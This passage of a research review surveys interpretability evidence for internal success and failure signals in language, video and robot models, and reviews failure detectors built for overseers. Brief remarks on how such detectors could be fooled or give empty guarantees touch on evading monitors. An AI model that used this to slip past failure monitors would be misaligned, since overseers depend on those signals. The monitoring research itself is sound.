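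The choice of contrast also matters. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the boundary axis, from the same kind of conversations by comparing the paragraph before the first +1 with the one after it. In ten of the trained copies, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word higher even where the word appeared only in the user's list. The value axis barely moved in the user's list (19.3% to 20.2%) but rose in the model's own response (24.1% to 35.9%). Steering an option along the boundary axis did raise its selection rate, from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, and the value axis how confident the assistant is in what it is doing. On that reading, at least two signals in a single game could reasonably be called "success".

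### Backtracking and declining to answer

Reasoning models are a natural place to test this because they repeatedly reach an answer and then either stop or start checking again. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied these moments in three open models with 32 billion parameters. Much of the checking was redundant. In 84% to 89% of attempts, the model proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed a different one.

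At each proposal, the researchers added a sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built two difference-in-means directions. The confidence direction is based on the difference between high and low ratings, and the commitment direction on the difference between the last proposal in an attempt and the earlier ones. They added or subtracted each direction at the end of a proposal.

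In Olmo 3 32B, adding the confidence direction lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or something similar by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 points. The commitment direction had effects of about the same size. Stated confidence differed by 4.7 points on the ten-point scale between adding and subtracting the confidence direction, but by only 1.1 points for the commitment direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular near the layers where steering worked best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 across the models. So changing the model's confidence can change whether it backtracks, but changing its tendency to backtrack has little effect on its stated confidence.

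The effect carries over to longer stretches of text. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering towards confidence after a proposal midway through the response, the rest of the response shrank by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, presumably because some of the suppressed doubts were useful.

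It is less clear whether the models use this direction without steering. In Olmo and Qwen 3 32B, unsteered activations lay further along the confidence direction when the model went on to commit to a proposed answer (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the third model, a Qwen network trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the correlation was zero, even though steering worked there too. In some attempts, the model gave up and settled on an answer because it had already been working for so long. A model may therefore usually stop for other reasons even if steering along this direction has a strong effect.

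Declining to answer is a simpler decision, and the evidence that models use their own estimate of success to make it is stronger in some respects. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured their confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted these decisions better than the difficulty of the question did, with an effect about ten times as large.

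To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B because they needed a model with open weights. They compared its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with those on 25 where it favoured an answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction could not just be separating right answers from wrong ones. They then steered Gemma along this direction. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

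Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect passed through confidence. They attributed 67% to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in the rule that maps confidence to a choice. The 67% is hard to interpret because "confidence in abstaining" is the probability that the model gives to the fifth option, which is nearly the same as the behaviour it is meant to explain. The steering direction has the same problem. The researchers built it from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it would probably change abstention whether or not it represented confidence in any richer sense.

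Another result from the same study is better evidence of what the decision to abstain depends on. Activations just before Gemma's answer predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. After controlling for two measures of confidence, answer probabilities and the model's own rating, the researchers found that the remaining information about correctness in the activations did not help predict abstention (0.51). In all four models, the model's own rating helped predict abstention even after controlling for answer probabilities, although it predicted correctness less well than they did. The models declined questions when their confidence was low, including some they would have answered correctly.

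Models also seem to form this estimate before anyone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model just after its answer changed the confidence it stated later. The model has not yet processed the request for a rating at that position, so it must store something about the answer's quality and retrieve it afterwards.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

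All these experiments changed whole directions. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked instead for individual entries of h that carry success information, and deleted them. Their framework comes from reinforcement learning, where the temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much a step changes the expected outcome:

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}).

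V is the value of the run, as before, and γ is a discount factor, here almost exactly 1. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is about +0.5, and if the next contains a mistake that lowers the chance to 0.2, δ is about −0.6. At the end of the run, the actual reward replaces γV(s_t), so if the value was 0.9 and the run fails, δ is −0.9.

Some dopamine-releasing brain cells in animals respond to errors of this kind, so Xu and colleagues call the entries of h that predict δ "dopamine neurons". They call the entries that predict V "value neurons". To find value neurons, they trained a small network to estimate V from h by minimising the squared TD errors, then ranked the entries by the total size of the weights leading out of them. The network predicted success almost as well with fewer than 1% of the entries.

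One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing the same number of random entries left accuracy at 77.0%. Zeroing value neurons in layer 5 lowered accuracy to 1.2%.

| Test | Intact model | Value neurons in layer 2 zeroed |
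|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC, science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA, factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions, factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Since factual recall hardly suffered, Xu and colleagues suggest that these entries may be specific to reward. They call the evidence preliminary because probes trained on different sets of attempts might select different entries, and because the selected entries might overlap with the few entries of h that can be far larger than the rest. Zeroing those large entries could break the computation whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues tested several groups of them in layer 2, and zeroing the most damaging group cut MATH500 accuracy only to 65.8%. This result makes the overlap explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Zeroing entries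 selected in the same way for predicting the next word also did no harm.

The signal from value neurons may also mostly reflect features of the question. Before the model started to answer, these neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two tests, while question length alone reached 0.62. If the neurons mostly carry information about the question, deleting them in the second layer could easily ruin a long calculation and spare a short factual answer, even if the network had no estimate of success. The experiment establishes that these neurons matter, but it is still a guess that they matter because they represent value.

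To find the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the value after each one by sampling several continuations. They kept only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3 and trained a second small network to predict the change. In their examples, one entry in layer 5 peaked when the model found the key step and dipped when it made an error. Zeroing value neurons in earlier layers disrupted this pattern, though they zeroed 20% of the entries in that test.

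The researchers also used the dopamine probe to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model generated four candidates for the next one, and their program added the candidate with the highest predicted δ to the solution. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing among the four at random and 67.3% for using the model's own probability that a candidate was correct. The comparison methods may have been weak, since for one model a majority vote did worse than a single answer. The search doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal, because the program reads it and makes the choice.

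### Three heads that check an answer

The clearest case of a model relying on a success signal comes from a very narrow task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries combinations and labels each one, writing "not 28" after 40 − 14 + 20 and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20. Training made the format so regular that the researchers knew exactly where each label would appear.

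The researchers suspected that the model checks a result against the target in the prompt. This would require attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target when the model reached a correct solution. Switching off all 33 made the model reject correct solutions almost every time.

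Lee and colleagues then ranked these heads by how strongly their weights activate later units that promote words such as "success". Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable checking. The model would find the solution, label it wrong and go on searching indefinitely. Switching off the later "success" units, whose meaning is easiest to interpret, had less effect. The model usually still wrote "this works", though with somewhat less certainty.

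Removing a component that normally operates is better evidence of natural use than adding a direction, but Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole circuit. Ranking the heads in other ways produced other small sets that also disabled checking when switched off. The same three heads were only partly responsible for checking in the base model, before reinforcement learning. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually rejected the right answer at first but soon corrected itself. The larger model evidently has other ways to recognize a right answer.

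Countdown also differs from most tasks in that the prompt contains what the model needs to check its answer. The signal is therefore much more closely tied to the truth than the value axis is, and it detects an outcome that has already occurred instead of predicting one. A coding agent comparing a program's output with a test's expected output is in a similar position. An agent deciding whether its design is sound has no given answer to compare it with, and Lee and colleagues expect judgments based on general knowledge to involve other components.

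### What reinforcement learning recruits

Countdown training seems to have sharpened a checking mechanism that the base model already had. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) make a similar but broader claim in *How's it going*. They trained several language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no obviously good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a punishment, and the rest were ordinary path. They then extracted one direction from the trained models for moves that led to the reward and another for moves that led to the punishment.

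The two directions were almost exactly opposite, and they affected behaviour unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment direction caused excessive backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty, while steering with the reward direction did the reverse. Both directions also influenced behaviour in models that had never been in the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model to connect particular emoji with an axis that already existed and could already influence its behaviour, which is what Han and colleagues mean by "recruits".

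The researchers call the axis they found "functional welfare", meaning how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals, and they make no claim about experience. The effects largely persisted when ordinary supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so reward itself may not be essential. The axis also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. If that result holds up, the axis contains some information about truth that the confidence measures miss.

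An independent replication by the developer davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, suggests that a model has to learn the task before its reward and punishment directions become opposed. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 after the model had mastered the maze. In Qwen3-4B it reached −0.54. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters never mastered the maze, and its two directions stayed roughly perpendicular, at +0.09. With only three models and one failure, we can't tell whether the Llama result is due to the model family or to not learning the task.

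### One mechanism or several?

The value axis and the functional welfare axis are the best candidates for a single mechanism. One comes from transcripts of a guessing game and the other from rewards in a maze, yet steering with either changes stated confidence and backtracking in the same way. Jiang and colleagues describe the two as related. But similar effects are weak evidence of a single mechanism, because Cheng and colleagues' confidence and commitment directions both controlled backtracking while lying almost perpendicular to each other. A better test would be to build both axes in one model, measure the angle between them, and remove one to see whether steering with the other still works.

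Most of the other evidence favours several mechanisms rather than one. The Countdown heads compare a result with a number in the prompt, which is a different task from estimating how a long attempt will end. In Gemma, the confidence implied by answer probabilities correlated only loosely with the confidence the model stated (about 0.3 to 0.4 across the models tested), and the activations contained largely separate information about each. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a direction in a base model that made its reasoning-trained version backtrack, but that direction alone could not account for when the model backtracked.

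Several kinds of evidence, such as a match with a target, feedback from a user or the ease of recalling an answer, may feed into a few general confidence signals, which then influence separate decisions about whether to stop, explain or abstain. Nobody has traced that whole path in one model. If they do work this way, a detector's coverage and reliability would depend heavily on where in the path it reads the signal. A detector that reads general confidence would apply to many tasks, but a favourite variable name could raise its score. A detector that reads the checking heads would be harder to fool in that way, but would not work on tasks where the model has no answer to check against.

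## Can vision and video models tell a successful action from a failed one?

Video models seem to carry some information about whether an action succeeded, but the evidence is thinner than for language models. The question is also slightly different, because a language model's activations reflect its own attempt at a task, while a video model processes footage of someone else's attempt. The most detailed study of an outcome signal in a video model used only two clips. Studies with thousands of clips find modest signals in networks that nobody trained to judge outcomes. The best results come from asking a vision-language model whether the task succeeded, and those depend more on the model's output than on its activations.

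### A strike and a gutter ball

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) studied an open 12-layer video transformer trained only to name the human action in a clip. The network divides a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames and turns each block into a token. An additional classifier token collects information for the final label.

Chereddy gave the network two ten-second clips. In one the ball hits the pins, and in the other it rolls into the gutter. The network labelled both "bowling", with nearly equal scores of 17.0 and 16.5. To find out whether it processed them differently, Chereddy subtracted the activations at each layer,

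Δ = h(strike) − h(gutter),

and measured the length of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average length rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. (Chereddy calls this an increase of over 300%, but growing to 3.3 times the original size is an increase of about 230%.) On Chereddy's reading, the network gradually builds up a representation of success and failure that the label never reveals.

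Chereddy used activation patching to try to identify which parts of the network build the representation of the outcome. Each layer has a block of attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Chereddy copied the output of one block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run, in layers 4 to 10, and measured how much of the final difference between the runs this recovered. Attention blocks recovered 37.7% to 54.4% and MLP blocks 42.1% to 60.2%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers the evidence and the MLP blocks compose the concept. However, the results show a difference of degree at most, since the MLP block led by only 2 to 14 percentage points in six of the seven layers and the attention block did better in layer 10.

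### Why two clips are not enough

A linear probe told the two clips apart perfectly from layer 0, before the network had done much processing. Chereddy calls this result misleading because the probe could be responding to any superficial difference between the clips. That seems right, but Δ comes from the same two clips, so it could also reflect a superficial difference.

Chereddy replies that Δ grows in the later layers, which suggests something more abstract than background texture. This would be good evidence if the differences between other pairs of videos did not grow in the same way, but they may well do so, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream and activations in transformers often get larger with depth. Chereddy does not report either of two obvious controls, which are repeating the measurement with two videos of strikes and dividing ‖Δ‖ by the typical size of the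 activations at each layer.

The size of a difference between activations is a poor guide to how much information it carries. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) blanked out random blocks of video and compared models' activations before and after. The activations of Google's VideoPrism barely changed (their cosine similarity stayed above 0.98), but a probe's accuracy at naming the action fell to 2.7%. The activations of Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 changed more, yet its probe still scored 46.1%.

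The patching results have a more specific flaw. If Δ_patch is the change that a patch causes in the last layer, Chereddy's formula is

recovery = (‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ‖) × sign(Δ_patch · Δ) × 100%.

The first factor compares the sizes of the two changes. The second shows only whether they point in broadly the same or opposite directions. If Δ is (10, 0) and a patch changes the activations by (0.1, 5), the formula gives a recovery of 50%, although the patch has moved the activations only 1% of the way towards the strike. Dividing Δ_patch · Δ by ‖Δ‖² would give the correct 1%.

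All 14 patches had a positive sign, so they probably pushed the activations somewhat towards the strike clip. But they would also do that if they carried information about the lane's colour. The large effect at every block is suspicious, because inserting activations from almost any other video might disturb the last layer about as much. Patching from a second gutter ball or an unrelated clip would test this, but Chereddy reports no such control.

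In another experiment, Chereddy deleted the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" label. The label's score fell by 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as strong evidence that the outcome circuit works independently of the classification. But the experiment measured only the label's score, so we don't know what happened to the outcome signal.

Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit might depend on features of this pair of clips, such as background textures, and says the most important next step is to test a larger sample. So far, the study shows only that a network processes two different bowling clips differently, which we would expect whether or not it represents success.

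### Evidence from many videos

A better test would use many strikes and gutter balls, filmed under the same conditions where possible, and train the probe on clips from some bowling alleys and test it on clips from others. It would compare the probe with simple baselines, such as the amount of motion in the clip, and with a probe on an untrained network. To test causation, researchers could compute a success direction from some clips, patch activations in others, and measure the shift along that direction. If the signal represents success in general rather than fallen pins, a probe trained on bowling should also work to some extent on basketball shots.

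*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind for a different question. The researchers trained probes to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. The videos came in matched pairs that differed at a single frame. In Meta's V-JEPA 2 models, the probes were near chance in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Because the early probes failed, differences in background can't explain the later success. The researchers also checked that the jump was not a general effect of depth. It appeared for detecting shuffled frames but not for counting objects.

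They then suppressed attention between nearby frames in the layers where the jump occurred. Accuracy on the possible-or-impossible task fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at labelling still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The experiment tested physical possibility rather than task success, but the same method could be applied to matched videos of bowling strikes and gutter balls.

The closest large test on failed human actions is older. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips from YouTube "fail" compilations and paid workers to mark the moment when things started to go wrong. A classifier then had to sort one-second pieces of video into intentional action, unintentional action and the transition between them. Like Chereddy's model, one of the networks they tested was trained only to name actions, though it was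 a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

| Features given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action-naming network, fine-tuned on this task | 64.0% |
| Action-naming network, unchanged, with a linear classifier | 53.6% |
| Untrained network, with a linear classifier | 48.2% |
| Amount of motion only | 44.0% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

So a network that learned to name actions contains information about whether an action is going as intended. But most of the information the linear classifier could use was also available from an untrained network, and learning to name actions added only about five points. With its weights unchanged, the same network located the start of the failure to within a second 69.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for always guessing a time near the middle and 88.0% for a human. Predicting failure was harder than recognising it. Even after fine-tuning,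 the network scored only 59.7% at predicting the start of a failure 1.5 seconds ahead, where chance was 50%.

Newer networks seem to pick up finer cues. Alrasheed and colleagues tested several on 1,992 clips of pretended or failed actions, such as a hand that moves as if to pick something up but closes on nothing. The V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting activations for the missing parts of a video, beat VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, in almost all 22 classes. Their lead was larger where the only clue was a lack of contact. This is encouraging because robots often fail by missing a grasp.

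There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The probe was itself a network with 15.9 million parameters, trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned part of the distinction itself instead of reading it from the model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes that the conclusions of a probing study depend strongly on how powerful the probe is. People who pretend on camera may also exaggerate their movements, which would make the clips easier to classify than real failures.

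Even networks trained on still images carry some information related to success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) mainly studied robot policies, but they also tested two general image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained linear probes on frames from 1,400 simulated robot runs to predict a score that stays at zero in failed runs and rises towards one in successful runs. On new tasks, the probes explained about 51% of the variation in this score. Random projections, which involve no learning, explained 39%, so much of the signal was available without a trained vision model.

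Models that generate video also have trouble with failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that seven models used to simulate robots' surroundings did poorly at reproducing how, when and under what conditions the robots fail. This finding concerns the generated video, not the models' activations.

### Learning goals from failure

The networks above either learned nothing about failure or had a classifier added afterwards. In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) instead trained a network on failures from the start, to teach it about goals. They argue that videos of competent people make it hard to separate what someone is doing from what they want, because the action usually achieves the goal, and that the difference is easier to see when an attempt fails. In their example, a man heats a wine bottle with a blowtorch, but his goal is to open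 it.

The network processed short clips separately, then used a transformer to relate them to one another. It learned, without labels for the people's goals, to classify each clip as coming before, during or after the start of a failure, and to detect sequences whose parts had been swapped or replaced.

It scored 77.9% on the three-way classification from the 2019 study, compared with 64.0% for the fine-tuned action-naming network. But it was slightly worse at locating the start of the failure to within a second (72.4% against 75.9%). Some of its advantage in classification may therefore come from having the context around each clip, since accidents in these videos nearly always follow intentional action.

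To test whether the network had learned about goals, the researchers asked workers what the person in each video was trying to do and what went wrong. They reduced the answers to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game", and trained a linear layer to predict these from the network's activations. The layer got 36.3% of the individual words right on average, compared with 30.0% for the action-naming network and 30.4% for random features. It got all three words right only 3.3% of the time. The network seems to have learned only a little about goals.

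Epstein and Vondrick also tried to "auto-correct" failures by adjusting the features of a failed action until the network classified it as intentional, while keeping the sequence consistent with what came before. Afterwards, the correct description of the goal appeared among the top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often, and the correct description of the failure 3.3 points less often. The method resembles later work on steering and has a similar weakness. It can change the classifier's answer without producing the features of a real success, and the small shift in the descriptions suggests that this is mostly what happened. Epstein and Vondrick compare the corrected features to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer.

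### The probability of "True"

Unlike these networks, a vision-language model can take a question about the outcome in words. *TOPReward* uses such models to judge videos of robots. Its prompt contains the video and a statement that the robot in it completes a named task. It then continues: "Decide whether the above statement is True or not. The answer is:". The researchers do not let the model write an answer. They read the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word, and define the score at time t as

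r_t = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

A probability of 0.9 gives a score of −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, so scores closer to zero are better. Scoring longer and longer portions of the same video produces a progress curve.

The researchers mainly compared their method with an earlier one, Generative Value Learning, which gives the model shuffled frames and asks it to write a progress number for each. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true order of the frames in successful runs. They used their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench, with 497 successful runs of 113 tasks, and 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of academic robot data.

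| Model | Test set | Probability of "True" | Written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | ManiRewardBench | 0.942 | 0.316 |
| Molmo2-8B | ManiRewardBench | 0.619 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open X-Embodiment | 0.874 | 0.218 |
| Molmo2-8B | Open X-Embodiment | 0.525 | −0.019 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Open X-Embodiment | 0.430 | 0.572 |

For the two open models, the probability of one word is a much better guide to progress than the numbers the models write. For Gemini, the strongest model tested, the written numbers are the better guide. The researchers suspect this is because Google's interface puts every prompt in a chat format. When they added a chat format to the prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, its correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500. This makes their explanation plausible, but they could not remove the format from Gemini to check it. Gemini may also be better than the open models at writing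 progress numbers.

The correlation is a weak test, because a score that simply rose with time would get a perfect 1. The comparison also favours the new method, which gets progressively longer videos in the correct order, while the older method gets shuffled frames. The new method could therefore do very well by giving longer videos higher scores, regardless of what happened in them.

To rule this out, the researchers scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions. They rescaled the grid of scores so that every row and column added up to 1, then measured the average weight on the correct pairs. It was 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.05 for random matching and 0.149 for Robometer-4B, a model trained specifically to judge robots. In a separate check on 150 successful runs, the mean score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one.

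The score therefore depends on the instruction. But a model could pass this test by recognising which objects are in the video, whether or not the robot succeeded. The researchers ran into this problem with another method, which scored the words of the instruction. An apple in view could make the word "apple" more likely even if nobody had peeled it. Overseers also should not read the scores as literal probabilities of success, because a score of −1.68 corresponds to a probability of about 0.19, yet those runs had all succeeded.

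A more direct test of success detection used 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. The method reached an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.930 for Robometer-4B and 0.728 for the older method. The method's score combined two measures rather than using r alone. The first was how much the log-probability of "True" rose relative to that of "False" between the start and end of the video. The second was the difference between "Yes" and "No" for a second question about the whole video. The researchers put both measures on a common scale and added them.

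These are high scores for a method that needs no training, but they may be somewhat inflated because the successes and failures seem to come mostly from different tasks. For this type of robot, the benchmark's successful runs cover 22 tasks and its failures cover 23, with only six in common. Scoring some tasks higher than others could therefore improve a detector's results, and a within-task AUROC would show how much this matters.

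The researchers also used the score to train a robot arm. They started with an existing policy, collected 50 human demonstrations for each of six tasks, and fine-tuned the policy to imitate them. Ordinary imitation gives every step equal weight. Here each step had the weight

min(exp(0.2 × (r_now − r_before)), 2),

so a step during which the score rose by 2 counted about 1.5 times as much as usual, and one during which it fell by 2 counted about 0.67 times as much. Each policy then had ten trials per task, with partial credit for completing part of a task. Weighting improved the result on all six tasks and raised the total from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. Putting a doll in a box went from 7 to 10 out of 10, while putting a toy car in a box went only from 2 to 3.

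Ten trials are too few to be confident about any single task, but a gain on all six is unlikely to be luck alone. It is less clear that the gain came from judging success, because the researchers compared their weights only with equal weights, not with weights from a simpler rule, such as favouring steps in which the arm moves quickly.

### How internal is a token probability?

*TOPReward* describes the probability of "True" as the model's internal "belief", but a token probability is an output. The network computes it last, just before producing a word, and under ordinary sampling the model would write "True" with exactly that probability. Some companies provide token probabilities even for models with closed weights, as Google did for Gemini here. The model that judges the video is also separate from the one that controls the robot. It is therefore an external judge that gives a graded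 answer, and a weaker example of an internal success signal than a probe on the acting model.

The 0.942 and 0.316 results both come from outputs, obtained with different prompts. The large gap between them is good evidence that a model's written numbers can understate what it can distinguish, but it doesn't show that the activations contain more than the outputs. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found evidence of that on phone screens, where probes detected failed steps much better than the same models' output scores did.

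A similar experiment would be easy to run on Qwen3-VL-8B, which has open weights. Researchers could train a probe on its middle layers and compare the probe with the probability of "True" on successes and failures of the same new tasks. The probe might do better. Adding a chat format roughly halved the model's correlation with progress even though the video was the same, so the model may still have represented the robot's progress while the probability of "True" reflected it less well.

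## Do robot policies register that they are failing?

Probes can often detect from a robot policy's activations that a run is going wrong, but only moderately well. On tasks the detector was not trained on, AUROC is usually between 0.7 and 0.85 in simulation, and in one large test on a real robot no method got above 0.64. There is much less evidence that the policies use this information themselves.

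A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements called a chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the model takes new images and outputs another. The model's activations therefore reflect its own attempt at the task, unlike those of the video models in the previous section.

### Reading the last layer

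Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a failure detector meant to work on tasks it had never seen. They tested it on three open VLAs called OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. Each time the policy produces a chunk, the detector takes the activations from the final layer, just before the network turns them into movements, and combines them into one vector e. A small two-layer network g maps each vector to a number, and the failure score adds up the results so far:

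s_t = sigmoid(g(e_1)) + sigmoid(g(e_2)) + … + sigmoid(g(e_t)).

If the first three terms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the score after three chunks is 1.2. The score can only rise, so a run that looks slightly wrong for a long time can get the same score as one that looks very wrong for a moment. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

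Each training label covers a whole run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. But because training pushes every term towards 1 in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones, a failed run's good early steps count as failures too. Kaur and colleagues tried to avoid this problem.

The main simulated test was LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Gu and colleagues trained the detector on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, then repeated this with different splits. The simulator stops a run as soon as it succeeds but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues scored all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

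The detector's AUROC on unseen tasks averaged 0.780 across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.739 for the best baseline. That baseline used the same activations and checked whether a new activation vector was closer to those from failed runs or successful ones. Since both methods used the activations, the four-point gap shows only the benefit of training a network to read them. Most of the gap comes from one simulator, SimplerEnv, where the detector scored 0.848 and the baseline 0.713. On π0-FAST, the baseline did better, scoring 0.846 to the detector's 0.804.

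Baselines that need only the policy's outputs are a better test of whether reading the activations helps. The best practical one measures how much successive chunks disagree. It scored 0.737 on the three combinations where it applies, while the detector averaged 0.795. The probabilities that the policies assign to their own action tokens did much worse, with the best version scoring about 0.62, against 0.770 for the detector on the same two policies. As with language models, the activations are a better guide than the model's output probabilities, but only modestly better than other signals available to an outsider.

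Gu and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions. For π0-FAST, activations from failing runs of different tasks moved into the same region, which they call a "failure zone". In one example, the activations entered it after the robot dropped a pot. But π0-FAST mostly fails in LIBERO by making unstable movements that carry the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. The failure zone may therefore represent a strange view of the arm, which a person watching would also notice.

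The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or pressing a button. The activations of successful and failed runs no longer separated clearly in the plot, and no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common. (Every task also had the same failure rate, so a detector gained nothing by recognising the hard ones.)

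### Setting the alarm

*SAFE* sets the failure score that triggers an alarm using conformal prediction, the method that Kaur and colleagues used for labelling steps. The simplest version records the highest failure score reached in each of 19 successful runs and sets the alarm at the largest of these. If a new successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of setting off the alarm. This limit holds however good or bad the detector is.

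The version in *SAFE* lets the level change over time:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and h_t is a margin computed from how much those runs vary. A new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the overseer has chosen.

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is reasonable when a robot repeats familiar tasks under the same conditions, but it fails when the robot gets a new task, which is the case *SAFE* was designed for. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false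 alarms, so a detector that never goes off would satisfy it.

### Warnings while there is still time

A warning is of little use if it comes too late to prevent the failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) therefore measured warnings against a "point of no return", after which the policy could no longer recover.

They ran OpenVLA 500 times, from 50 starting positions on each of the LIBERO-10 tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. To find the point of no return in a failed run, they restored the simulator to moments in the run and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the run's value at that moment. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment after which this share never rises above 0.1. With four continuations, a share that low means none succeeded.

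The estimate is rough, because a state from which the policy recovers a quarter of the time will still produce four failures in a row about 32% of the time. It also applies only to this policy, so a person taking over might still rescue the run. The randomness sometimes helped, as when a robot stuck against the roof of a microwave shook itself free.

To build the detector, Rogers and colleagues encoded the activations with a sparse autoencoder of 2,048 features, averaged each feature over the last 40 steps, and trained a logistic probe to predict the outcome. They held out 95 runs for testing. Before the point of no return, the features separated later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). The raw activations scored 0.65, but the two intervals overlap so much that the features may be no better.

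| Alarm level (predicted probability of failure) | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

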